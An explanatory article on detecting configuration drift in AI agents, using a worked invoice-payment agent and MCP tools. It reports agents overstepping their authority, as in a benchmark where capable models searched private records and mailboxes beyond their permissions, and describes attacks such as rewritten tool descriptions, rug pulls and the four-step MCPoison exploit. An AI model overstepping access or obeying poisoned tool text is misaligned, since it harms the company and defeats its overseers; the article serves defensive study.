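# Configuration drift detection for AI agents: baselines, replayed traces and unauthorized tool calls

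## What an agent's configuration is and how it drifts

Configuration drift detection for AI agents means checking whether an agent still runs with its approved settings. The term comes from server administration, where configuration drift means that a running system no longer matches its written specification. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on cloud infrastructure, still uses the term in that sense. An agent's behaviour varies even when nobody has changed its settings, so operators also record what the agent does and check that record against written rules.

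An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it act. The model acts only by writing tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email to a certain address. The software runs the function and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes MCP servers, which are programs that offer data and tools, and MCP clients, which are the AI applications that connect to them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, sets out the rules for tools. A client sends one kind of request to get a server's list of tools and another to run a tool. Each entry in the list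 is a tool definition, made up mainly of a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the arguments.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the model uses a tool's free-text description to decide whether and when to call the tool, and that the protocol does not validate this text. Anyone who rewrites a sentence in the description can change what the agent does without changing any program code.

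An agent's configuration is everything people set outside the conversation that shapes what the agent does or may do: its model, instructions, tools, permissions and approval rules. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists similar contents for configuration files and adds credentials for outside services. The configuration doesn't include what the agent reads or remembers while it works, and MITRE has a separate entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, for attacks through an agent's memory or the earlier messages in a thread. The boundary is blurred because a remembered preference can steer an agent for months, much as a setting would.

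A baseline is the record of the approved configuration. Configuration drift is any difference between that configuration and the one in use, whether accidental, careless or malicious. The policy is the set of written rules that permit a tool call, forbid it or require approval for it. An unauthorized tool call is one that the policy in force at the time did not permit, whether or not the call succeeded. A trace is the ordered record of a run, with its inputs, tool calls, arguments, results and decisions.

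### The invoice agent

Take a company whose finance department uses an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent reads incoming email, looks up each invoice in the company's ledger and drafts a payment. The finance manager releases the day's drafts to the bank every evening in one batch. The manager approved this configuration:

| Part | Approved setting |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version of a commercial language model, which the provider runs |
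| Instructions | Match each invoice to the ledger; draft payments only to the bank account that the ledger holds for the supplier; ignore new bank details that arrive by email |
| Tools | `read_email` and `draft_payment`, which the company runs itself; `find_invoice`, from an MCP server that the supplier of the accounting software runs |
| Permissions | Read the finance department's shared mailboxes and the ledger; create payment drafts, but not release them |
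| Approval rule | The agent drafts payments of up to €5,000 on its own; a clerk approves any larger draft before the call runs |

The company's policy allows the agent to read the invoices mailbox, look up invoices and draft payments of up to €5,000 to accounts in the ledger. Larger drafts need the clerk's approval, and the policy forbids everything else. The agent's permissions are looser than the policy in one place, because the mail system grants access by department and so lets the agent's account open every shared mailbox in finance. Such gaps are easy to leave, so whether the agent was able to do something has to be checked separately from whether the policy allowed it.

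### Four causes of drift

The most common cause is an approved change that nobody recorded in the baseline. In December the finance manager agrees that the agent may draft up to €8,000 without the clerk. An engineer changes the setting, but the baseline still says €5,000. Every later comparison then flags a difference that staff know is harmless, and if an intruder later raises the limit to €50,000, the alert appears on a line they have learned to ignore. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), which describes an open-source governance layer for agents, uses "definition drift" for a related case: after approval, someone swaps the model, adds a tool that can write data or weakens the instructions, without a new review. Comparing the configuration with the baseline gives the same result whether or not the manager agreed to the change, so only a record of the decision can show which happened.

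Agents also gain tools one at a time. The invoice agent gets a tool that searches the web for a supplier's registration, and a month later a tool that sends email, so that it can ask suppliers for missing order numbers. Each request is sensible on its own, but together they let an agent that only read financial data and drafted payments also read pages written by strangers and send the ledger's contents to any address. Shen and colleagues describe attacks of this form, in which individually harmless tools are chained to send data out. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it will tend to miss the combined effect.

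*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording tools, autonomy, approvals and similar properties as typed fields, so that a program can identify risky changes between versions. Its test found every change in authority that the format can represent, but this does not show that it would find every dangerous change. Quadri's scoring also tries to account for combinations of risk factors. In a worked example of a bank's loan-review agent, each tool that can write adds 4 points, access to financial data adds 20, and having both an administrator's tool and financial data multiplies the score by 1.25. The default weights come from expert judgement, so the score can flag an agent for review but does not measure the likelihood of harm.

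A supplier's update can change an agent's configuration even when the company edits nothing. Model Context Protocol allows a server's set of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should, but need not, announce a new list, and the notice goes only to clients that have subscribed to it. The July version of the protocol retired the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so each request now travels on its own and there is no opening exchange at which to check the tools regularly. Suppose the accounting supplier rewrites the description of `find_invoice` to ask for the full text of the email "for better matching". The invoice agent may start sending its correspondence to an outside firm the same afternoon.

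The supplier in that example may mean well, but a harmful change would reach the company by the same route. A rug pull, one of the 38 threats that Shen and colleagues list, is a change that makes a tool harmful after someone has approved it. An outsider can produce the same effect by breaking into a tool that agents already use, which MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* treats as a separate technique.

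An attacker can also edit the company's own files. MITRE's catalogue lists this as *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081), which covers changes to an agent's instructions, its knowledge sources and the settings of its connected tools. Unlike manipulating a single conversation, editing the configuration has an effect that outlasts the running agent and reaches every agent that shares the file. MITRE pays particular attention to the settings that make an agent wait for a human. In the invoice example, an intruder with write access to the configuration folder could raise the approval limit to €50,000 and delete the sentence about new bank details. A forged invoice would then be enough to make the agent draft a payment while following its instructions.

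### Two separate questions

Detecting a configuration change takes different evidence from detecting a tool call that the policy forbids. Comparing the current configuration with the baseline reveals a change without running the agent. Finding a forbidden call requires a trace and the policy that was in force. Quadri's list of threats also separates the two. Definition drift shows up when a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the configuration, no longer matches the stored one, while a counter records tool calls outside the permitted set as the agent runs.

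All four combinations can occur with the invoice agent:

| | Every call was within the policy | At least one call was outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Configuration unchanged** | The agent drafts €900 to the account in the ledger | The agent opens the payroll mailbox to find out why an invoice is late |
| **Configuration changed** | Someone has raised the approval limit to €50,000, but no invoice above €5,000 arrived that week | After the same change, the agent drafts €30,000 and no clerk sees the request |

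A changed configuration can therefore be unsafe even after a week of traces with no problems, because the higher limit is just as dangerous in a week when no large invoice arrives.

The payroll mailbox case is also plausible. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. They built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that is laborious but sufficient and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. The permitted steps return some realistic detail that makes the shortcut look like the natural next move, but no text tells the agent to take it. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the contact record it needs but still searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

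Cao and colleagues ran 13 models and counted a run as a violation when the name and arguments of a tool call matched an entry on a list of forbidden calls. The models that completed more than 90% of the tasks committed violations in 43% to 61% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 92% of the tasks and committed violations in 57% of its runs. The tasks could generally be completed without a violation, since at least one run did so on 86% of those analysed. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate, at 3%, but it completed only 27% of the tasks, which explains much of its low rate.

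These rates do not carry over to ordinary offices, because the benchmark puts a temptation into every task. Cao and colleagues call it a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in deployment. People who audited 20 of the tasks also judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. Cao and colleagues draw the agent's boundary partly from unwritten professional norms, so some of the violations they count would be unauthorized tool calls only in a company that had written those norms into its rules. The experiment does show that capable agents can make forbidden calls even when every setting is as approved. Cao and colleagues call this authorization drift, but the term describes the agent's behaviour, not a change in its configuration.

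Even an agent that stays within its bounds gives different results from run to run. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports seven runs of one financial research agent on the same 18 questions, with the same configuration and judge. The agent met 105 to 123 of 149 criteria per run, and 15 to 28 criteria changed between pass and fail from one run to the next. The cost of a single question ranged from about a sixth to more than five times what it was in the previous run. If the invoice agent does worse on Tuesday than on Monday, that alone is weak evidence that anyone changed it.

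### Where the two checks come from

Both checks are older than language models. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, describe a program they wrote for Unix computers after a series of internet break-ins, when administrators struggled to find all the back doors intruders had left. Administrators already kept checklists of each file's length, owner and date of last change, but an intruder with full control of the machine could alter a file without changing those values. Tripwire stores a hash of each file's contents, later recomputes it and reports any file whose hash no longer matches, along with files that have appeared or vanished. Log files grow every day, so the administrator also specifies which attributes of which files may change without a report.

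Kim and Spafford (1994) reported that thousands of sites were using the program by February 1994. Users said it had caught intruders. It had also revealed a failing disk and configuration changes that colleagues had made without telling anyone, two uses Kim and Spafford had not foreseen. Comparing fingerprints reveals a difference but not its cause. Two of their precautions apply directly to an agent's baseline. They advised keeping the fingerprint database on read-only media, because an intruder who can rewrite it can defeat the scheme. They also warned against automating its updates too far, because reviewing an update matters as much as reviewing an alarm.

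Tripwire does not monitor what an unaltered program does once it runs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) studied running programs by recording their system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file or start another program. They slid a short window along traces of normal runs and noted which calls followed which, and at what distance. Then they did the same with new traces and counted the pairs missing from the normal record. In their small example, comparing each call in an eight-call trace with the next three gives 18 pairs. Replacing one call produces four mismatches, or 22% of the pairs.

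For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries, so normal behaviour was compact enough to store and check. With windows of 11 calls, one attack on sendmail produced 5.2% mismatches and another only 0.3%. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss intruders who used someone else's account and attacks that left the order of calls normal.

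Forrest and colleagues' method also ignores the arguments of each call, so it could not distinguish a draft of €900 from one of €90,000. That would be a serious gap for an agent that handles money. Forrest and colleagues contrast their work with that of Fink, Levitt and Ko, who wrote down which operations a program may perform, including their parameters, instead of learning what was normal from examples. Policy replay, which checks an agent's recorded tool calls against a written policy, is closer to Fink, Levitt and Ko's approach and can test the amount and payee of every draft.

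## Recording the baseline

A program can compare a running agent with its approved configuration only if someone has recorded that configuration in a fixed form. For the invoice agent, an engineer picks the settings that matter, writes them in one agreed layout, computes a hash of the text and signs the hash. The company then stores the result with the approver's name and the date.

### Choosing the fields

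A setting belongs in the baseline if changing it could alter what the agent does or is allowed to do. For the invoice agent, the baseline includes the model's name, the full instructions, the three tool definitions, the address of the accounting supplier's server, the mailboxes the agent can open and the €5,000 limit. It excludes the number of invoices processed and the time of the last restart. If the hash included the invoice count, every invoice would raise an alert.

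Quadri's governance software, KYA, hashes a fixed list of fields. It leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details, so the same definition gives the same hash on every run. Quadri gives the number of fields as 18, but the printed list has 19 names:

| Subject | Hashed fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | `agent_key`, `name`, `description`, `extends` |
| Model and instructions | `model`, `system_prompt` |
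| Tools and powers | `tools`, `denied_tools`, `security_caps`, `access_level`, `can_override`, `can_revert`, `can_delegate_to` |
| Human control | `human_loop`, `required_roles` |
| Data, origin and regulation | `data_classes`, `provenance`, `model_trust`, `compliance_scope` |

The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to recompute a hash independently, because one field more or less gives a different result.

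The list also has no obvious place for an amount of money, since the `human_loop` field holds a mode, such as "hybrid", rather than a threshold. Unless the invoice agent's €5,000 limit appears in its instructions or in a tool entry, someone could raise it to €50,000 without changing the hash. A company that adopts a ready-made list therefore has to check it against its own approval rules.

Quadri argues that an explicit list lets an auditor see what the company monitors. But if a software update adds a setting, such as a switch that makes the agent resubmit rejected drafts, turning it on won't change the hash until someone adds it to the list. The company could instead hash everything except the settings it has listed as harmless. A new setting would then raise an alert the day it appeared, but each software update would also cause more false alarms. For an agent that drafts payments, detecting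 new settings is probably worth the extra false alarms.

### Canonical form

Programs often store settings as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Two programs may write the same settings in a different order or with different indentation. A hash depends on every character, so each version would produce a different hash even though the agent's settings were identical.

A canonical form removes these differences. KYA uses the one that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define, and then applies SHA-256, a common hash function. Suppose an engineer types part of the invoice agent's configuration like this:

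```
{
  "tools": ["draft_payment", "find_invoice", "read_email"],
  "approval_limit_eur": 5000.00,
  "instructions": "Draft payments only to the account in the ledger."
}
```

The company's configuration system later exports the same settings in another order, with the limit written as 5000:

```
{"instructions": "Draft payments only to the account in the ledger.",
 "approval_limit_eur": 5000,
 "tools": ["draft_payment", "find_invoice", "read_email"]}
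```

The canonical form sorts the names, drops the spaces and line breaks between elements and writes each number in one fixed way. Both versions become the same single line, which this page may wrap:

```
{"approval_limit_eur":5000,"instructions":"Draft payments only to the account in the ledger.","tools":["draft_payment","find_invoice","read_email"]}
```

Both therefore give the same hash. If someone deletes the word "only", the instruction no longer rules out other accounts, and the hash changes completely. Correcting a comma would also change it completely, so the hash doesn't show how much a change matters.

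Rundgren and colleagues' method sorts names but keeps the order of lists, so the hash changes if the agent's software collects the same tools in a different order. A company that considers the order irrelevant has to sort the tools before hashing them.

Text that looks identical on screen can also produce different hashes. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows "é" to be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and Rundgren and colleagues require programs to preserve text exactly as it is. This rule can cause a puzzling alert when someone retypes a supplier's name, but it also reveals when an attacker has replaced a letter in a web address with a lookalike from another alphabet.

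Some data must be corrected before hashing. Rundgren and colleagues forbid an object from containing the same name twice. If a file had two approval limits, €5,000 and €50,000, one program might read the first value and another the last. Long numbers can also cause errors, because the format represents every whole number exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion. Beyond that, rounding can turn two different account numbers into the same text, and Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as strings of characters.

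JSON has no type for dates either. An earlier shortcut in KYA's log gave a date and the same date written as text the same hash, so an attacker could have swapped one for the other. Quadri fixed this by adding the type's name to the text before hashing.

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, so a company cannot assume every tool follows it. The baseline should name the canonical form and the hash function, or an auditor may be unable to reproduce the hash years later.

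### Signing and storing the record

A bare hash gives little protection against an intruder who can overwrite it, because they could change the instructions and store a new hash to match. A digital signature makes this harder because the intruder would also need the private key used to sign the hash. In KYA, the company signs the hash with its private key when it registers an approved definition, and auditors verify the signature with the matching public key. The agent and the people who can edit its settings must not have access to the private key, because anyone who holds it can approve a false baseline.

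The stored record needs the full text of the instructions as well as the hash. With only the hash, a reviewer could tell that the instructions had changed but not how. The record should also give the approver, the date and the reason. When the finance manager raised the limit to €8,000 in the earlier case, such a record would have spared staff the repeated alerts.

An approval can also expire. Quadri's risk scoring adds 10 points when an approval is pending, 20 when it has expired and 30 when a reviewer has rejected the agent. It adds another 10 points for twenty or more new versions within 30 days, which is sensible because a manager who signs that many versions is unlikely to read each one closely.

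### Versions and rollback

KYA adds a new numbered version for each definition and never overwrites an old one. For the invoice agent, the history might look like this:

| Version | In use from | Approval limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November | €5,000 | First approval |
| 2 | 1 December | €8,000 | Finance manager's decision |
| 3 | 12 January | €8,000 | New tool for searching the web |
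| 4 | 20 January | €8,000 | Rollback to version 2 |

The rollback on 20 January creates version 4, a copy of version 2 with a note. Versions 2 and 4 have the same hash because the hash leaves out version numbers and dates. In March, an investigator who checks which tools the agent had on 15 January finds version 3. If the rollback had erased version 3, the web searches in that week's traces would seem to come from a tool the agent never had.

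Each KYA version has two timestamps. The program that submits the version supplies `occurred_at`, and the database's clock supplies `created_at`. Suppose an intruder raises the limit on 12 March and submits a version dated 1 December, hoping it will pass for the manager's decision. The timestamps will be 101 days apart. Quadri's explanations for such a gap include backdating, a slow data pipeline and an incorrect clock, so the gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering. Comparing the timestamps also helps only if the intruder cannot edit the table or reset the database's clock.

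Quadri works at Veldt Labs, the company that publishes KYA. The paper shows that drift detection runs, but not how well it works in practice. The test ran nine phases on each of four databases, and all 36 combinations passed. One of the phases covered versioning and drift detection. A chart illustrates a hash that stays the same for 17 days and changes on day 18, after someone edits the instructions without a review. The 89% detection rate in the paper's summary is for 1,200 hostile prompts, not configuration changes.

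Quadri does not report how many harmful changes in real companies touch a listed field, or how many alerts come from harmless edits such as a corrected spelling in the description. These figures would be more useful than a detection rate for changes to the listed fields, since a correct hash catches practically all of those changes. KYA's comparison algorithm belongs with the checks that run after approval.

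### References and contents

A baseline may record either a reference, such as "server X, version 1.2", or the contents, meaning the text of every tool definition the server returned on the day of approval. A reference tells a reader where to look, but the definitions found there may have changed since approval.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) shows the danger of relying on references with the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper". A user approves version 1.0, which sets a downloaded picture as the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the program on its server so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The provider keeps the version number at 1.0 so that the user isn't asked to approve the tool again. A baseline that held only the tool's name and version would still match the changed tool.

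For the invoice agent, the two kinds of record look like this:

| Part | Reference | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | File name and version number | Full text |
| `find_invoice` | Supplier's server, version 1.2 | Name, description and argument format as received |
| Mailbox access | Membership of the finance group | Names of the mailboxes that the group can open |
| Model | Provider's name for the version | Not available to the company |

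The mailbox entry is the easiest to get wrong. When an administrator creates a new shared mailbox for finance, the agent can open it at once through its existing group membership. A baseline that lists each mailbox the agent can open would show this change, which a record of group membership alone would miss because the membership stays the same.

If a company lists only tool names in KYA's `tools` field, the supplier can rewrite the description of `find_invoice` without changing the hash. If the company includes the full definitions, the rewrite changes the hash.

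The company has only a reference to the model, because the provider runs it. Recording contents has limits for tools too, because the record covers only what the server shows to its clients. In the wallpaper example, the tool's provider changed a program on its own server, and the tool's name and description could have stayed the same word for word.

### Signed tool definitions

Under the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the extension to MCP that Bhatt and colleagues propose, the provider signs each tool's definition. The signed text includes the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change requires a new signed version. The user's software gets the provider's public key from a trusted source, such as a key registry, and can hide or block any tool without a valid signature.

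After checking the signature, the software looks for an earlier approval. If there is none, or if the version is newer than the approved one, it prompts the user to approve the tool. If the version number is the same, it compares the hash of the contents with the stored hash and prompts again if they differ. This catches changes made without a new version number. If the version is older, Bhatt and colleagues' sample code issues a warning and leaves local policy to determine whether to allow or block the tool. Blocking is the safer default, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

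Under ETDI, the accounting supplier would have to sign its rewritten description of `find_invoice` as version 1.3, and the company's software would ask for approval before the agent used it. The invoice agent runs unattended for much of the day, so the request has to reach the finance manager, and the tool has to stay off until the manager answers. If any employee could click through the prompt, the company would have a signed record of approval for a change that nobody had properly considered.

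A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's key signed the tool definition and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the definition is harmless, because a dishonest provider or a thief with the key can sign a harmful one. The signature also does not cover the program that runs on the server. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the technical description of the service behind the tool, so that changes to its interface require a new version. That would catch a new input field, but not a server that accepts the same input and secretly keeps a copy.

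ETDI also assumes that the user and the user's software are trustworthy. An intruder who controls the invoice agent's computer could add a false entry to the list of approvals, and the provider's signature would not prevent it. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible but did not report how many attacks it stops or how often users approve a bad update. They acknowledge that frequent approval requests could burden users.

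### Guidance from cloud providers and governments

*AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, part of Amazon Web Services' advice to companies that run agents, recommends describing infrastructure in code and keeping that code under version control. The code consists of text files from which software can rebuild the servers and services. If people instead keep the approved configuration in a wiki or in the settings page of a web console, drift detection has no reliable standard for comparison.

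Many settings that shape an agent's behaviour do not fit in such files. AWS lists system prompts, guardrail settings, tool permissions and decision boundaries, and recommends keeping them in a separate versioned store with strict access controls. Changes to a live agent should require a written justification and sign-off, and AWS warns against treating prompts as low-risk text that needs no approval. Its advice also covers model parameters, for which KYA's printed list has no separate field. AWS also recommends recording who made each change, which would help the invoice company tell the finance manager's decision from an intruder's edit.

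AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* places companies on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, staff keep prompts inside program code or maintain them by hand, with no version history. At the third level, each prompt passes through the stages Draft, Review, Active and Archived, and the company has tested its rollback instructions. At the fourth, software restores the approved configuration when it detects drift.

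Automatic restoration depends on an accurate baseline. In the case of the unrecorded €8,000 limit, the software would keep resetting the limit to €5,000. The scale is advice from a vendor, AWS, which recommends its own products at most levels and offers no data on how much each level reduces incidents. Keeping prompts in a separate, versioned store does not require those products.

Government guidance puts more weight on what an agent may do. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) published the Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It treats design and configuration risks separately from risks from privileges, behaviour, structure and accountability.

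In its announcement, ASD's ACSC (2026) advised organisations to deploy agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control privileges. On 24 July, ASD's ACSC (2026) added that an agent should have only the permissions it needs for its approved tasks. The baseline should therefore record the agent's approved tasks alongside its permissions, because a reviewer cannot judge whether a permission is necessary without knowing the task.

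### A baseline from a compromised system

The easiest way to make a baseline is to copy the settings of the agent that is already running, but the copy will include any changes an intruder has already made. Suppose someone deleted the sentence about new bank details from the invoice agent's instructions in October, and the company took its first baseline in November. Every later comparison would match until an engineer restored the sentence, which would raise an alert.

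It is safer to write the baseline from the documents the manager approved, install the agent from it, and then compare the installed agent with the baseline. A colleague who did not write the instructions should read the full text before the manager signs. For `find_invoice`, the company can ask the supplier for the definition through a channel other than the server and compare it with what the server returns.

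AWS also recommends taking regular snapshots of the development, testing and live systems and comparing them. The comparison would expose an intruder who had changed only the live agent, but not one who had changed the master file from which the company installs all three.

ETDI has a similar weakness when a tool is first used. There is no earlier version to compare against, so the check relies on the provider's signature and the user's first approval. A tool that was harmful from the start can have a valid signature and the user's approval.

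When a company discovers a compromise late, staff can help limit the damage by searching the version history for the first version that contains the harmful text and restoring the one before it. KYA can also record which agent another was copied from. If the original's risk score rises, KYA adds 8 points to the score of each direct copy, 4 to copies of those copies and 2 to the next generation. Reviewers can use the higher scores to identify agents that may have inherited the same fault, but somebody has to find the fault in the original first.

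### A baseline with too many permissions

The invoice agent can open the payroll mailbox, although the policy does not allow it to. An accurate baseline would include this access, and a comparison would never report it, because the access has not changed since the approval. Signing the baseline also makes the access look like something the finance manager chose.

Before anyone signs, the engineer checks the permissions against the task by naming the step that requires each one. The agent must read the invoices mailbox to find new invoices and the ledger to match them, but no step requires the payroll mailbox. The engineer therefore asks the mail administrator to give the agent access to only the invoices mailbox instead of all the department's mailboxes.

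The record has to be detailed enough for this check to work. KYA's `access_level` field distinguishes reading from writing and administration, so its value would be "read" for both the payroll and invoices mailboxes. The `data_classes` field could show the difference, but only if someone had declared that the agent can reach personal data.

Automatic scoring can miss permissions for a similar reason. KYA identifies tools that write data partly by their name prefixes, such as `create_` or `delete_`. This rule misses tools that write data but have an unlisted prefix, unless the company's catalogue restricts them to certain roles.

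Once the mail administrator narrows the agent's access, the company records a new version of the baseline that lists the invoices mailbox by name. If anyone later gives the agent access to the payroll mailbox again, the agent's list of mailboxes will no longer match the baseline.

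## Comparing the running configuration with the baseline

Once the company has signed a baseline, a program can compare it with the invoice agent's running configuration. The comparison is simple, but it is harder to decide when to run it and what to do about any differences.

### Finding the changed fields

Quadri sets out KYA's comparison as a short algorithm:

1. Read the configuration in use.
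2. Keep only the fields on the baseline's list.
3. Write those fields in canonical form and compute their hash.
4. Compare this hash with the approved one. If they match, report no drift and stop.
5. If they differ, use the approved hash to look up the full approved configuration, compare the two versions field by field and return the fields that changed.

Suppose someone gives the invoice agent a `send_email` tool and raises its payment limit to €50,000:

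| Field | Approved | In use |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_limit_eur` | 5000 | 50000 |
| `instructions` | Draft payments only to the account in the ledger. | Draft payments only to the account in the ledger. |
| `tools` | `draft_payment`, `find_invoice`, `read_email` | `draft_payment`, `find_invoice`, `read_email`, `send_email` |
| `invoices_processed` | Not on the list | 1204 |

Step 2 drops the invoice count. The hash of the other three fields doesn't match the approved one, so step 5 returns two changes:

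```
approval_limit_eur: 5000 -> 50000
tools: added "send_email"
```

KYA then logs the result and queues it for a reviewer. KYA's own list has no field for a payment limit, so a reviewer using that list would have seen only the new tool.

KYA's result can identify a list entry by its position, so `tools[3]` means the fourth tool, counting from zero. This works for `send_email`, which comes last in alphabetical order, but a tool called `check_supplier` would come first and push the others down one place. A comparison by position would then report four differences instead of one. Matching the tools by name before comparing them avoids this.

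The approved hash must come from the last version someone approved, which may not be the newest version in the history. Otherwise, an intruder could change the agent, save the result as a new version and get a match.

The program must also read the settings the agent is actually using. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a failure in mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner that Bharti runs. The scanner judges MCP servers by their descriptions in a public registry. In July 2026, 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts rested on descriptions that the registry no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the scanner had read an outdated copy of the registry, so the verdict was out of date from the start. The invoice company would make a similar mistake if it hashed the configuration file on disk while the agent was still running with settings loaded a week earlier.

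Bharti's first count was 781, but 34 of those were false alarms. The scanner removed spaces from the ends of each description before hashing it, and the program that checked the scanner did not. Using the same code to compute both hashes prevents this error.

Sometimes the program cannot read the configuration. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested remote MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The comparison therefore needs a third result, "could not read", besides "match" and "mismatch". If the program treated no response as a match, a supplier could hide a changed definition by not answering the check.

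### Declared and actual approval

KYA's second check compares the declared level of human approval with what happens in practice. In the "hybrid" mode, for example, the agent handles some actions alone and a person approves others. For each run, KYA records the declared mode and the mode that applied. It then adds up the records and flags agents whose runs don't match their declared mode.

Quadri gives the example of an agent declared hybrid that runs without a human 90% of the time. Quadri considers this a regulatory problem under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns human oversight.

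For the invoice agent, however, handling 90% of payments alone could be correct. If it drafts 200 payments in a week and 20 exceed the €5,000 limit, the clerk should approve those 20 and the agent should handle the other 180 alone. If the approval software breaks and lets the 20 large drafts through without approval, the agent's share rises to 100%, even though every setting still matches the baseline. The company should compare the number of approvals with the number of drafts above the limit.

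The program that checks for drift should take the approval limit from the baseline, not from the running configuration. If an intruder has raised the running limit to €50,000, a program that uses the new figure will not check for approvals on smaller amounts, so it will find nothing wrong when they are missing.

### When to run the comparison

The company can run the comparison at four points:

| Timing | Advantage | Weakness |
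|---|---|---|
| At start-up | Finds changes before the agent begins work | Misses changes made while the agent runs |
| Before each tool call | Can stop a call that relies on a changed setting | Adds work to every call |
| On notice of a change | Finds an announced change within moments | Misses changes that nobody announces |
| On a schedule | Does not depend on anyone announcing the change | Finds changes late and misses those reversed between scans |

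A start-up check gives little protection to an agent that runs for weeks without a restart. Before each call, the company can check the settings it holds itself, such as the payment limit, with little overhead. It can also hash the copy of `find_invoice`'s definition that it is about to show the model. Getting a fresh copy from the accounting supplier takes another request each time, and the agent may have to stop when the supplier's server is down.

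*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a design that scans the agent's configuration whenever someone saves a change to it in version control, and also at fixed intervals. Both kinds of scan read the files in version control, so they would miss an edit that an intruder makes only to the live agent. To find that edit, a scan has to read the settings the agent is using. The design also regularly queries the model's provider to check whether the model version has changed.

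If a scan runs every 24 hours and a change is equally likely to happen at any time between scans, the next scan finds it 12 hours later on average and almost 24 hours later at most. Scanning every hour would reduce the average delay to 30 minutes.

This calculation assumes that the change is still there when the scan runs. Suppose an intruder raises the invoice agent's limit at 16:00, deletes the sentence about new bank details and sends a forged invoice for €30,000. The finance manager releases the day's drafts at 18:00, and the intruder restores the original settings at 18:30. The change lasted two and a half hours, so a daily scan at a random time would have about a 10% chance of finding it (2.5 ÷ 24). A scan at 02:00 every night would miss it.

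The company could instead scan just before the evening release and hold the batch if anything has changed. The intruder could still avoid detection by restoring the settings at 17:00, after the agent has drafted the payment. Checking each `draft_payment` call against the baseline before it runs would prevent this, and a trace would show a €30,000 draft without the clerk's approval.

### MCPoison: approval by name

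Frequent checks are of little use if they compare only tool names. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, had this flaw until July 2025. A Cursor project can include a file that lists MCP servers, each with a name, a command that runs on the user's computer and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry once and then identified it by name alone.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, show how an attacker could exploit this. They work at the security company Check Point and named the flaw MCPoison. The attack had four steps:

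1. The attacker, who can edit a shared project, adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints some text.
2. A colleague opens the project and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with one that gives the attacker control of the colleague's computer.
4. Cursor runs the new command without asking, and runs it again every time the colleague opens the project.

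The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker needed permission to change the shared project or some way to edit files on the victim's computer. A CISA assessment in the record listed no known exploitation as of 4 August 2025.

Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a request for approval.

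The new check is stricter than comparing canonical forms, which ignore spaces between elements. This causes little trouble in a short file that people rarely edit, but if a program reformatted the file every day, users would soon learn to approve the requests without reading them. The check also covers only the entry itself, so it would not detect a change to a program if the command that starts it stayed the same.

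The invoice company would have the same flaw if its baseline listed `find_invoice` only by name.

### How often registered servers change

The number of alerts depends on how often suppliers change their tools. Bharti studied 120 observations of the official public registry of MCP servers, covering 19,099 servers over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. For each server, Bharti hashed the whole registry entry and, separately, its description, which is limited to 100 characters.

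The median rate of change was about 1.47% of entries a day. If every server were equally likely to change each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

Bharti's direct measurement was 11.9%. The calculation overestimates the share because a small group of servers changes repeatedly. Among servers with at least ten intervals of data, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. New servers also changed more often. Among servers that Bharti could follow from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

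Re-checking only the servers that change most can miss most of the servers whose descriptions later change. Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes and selected the top 5%. This group included only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed.

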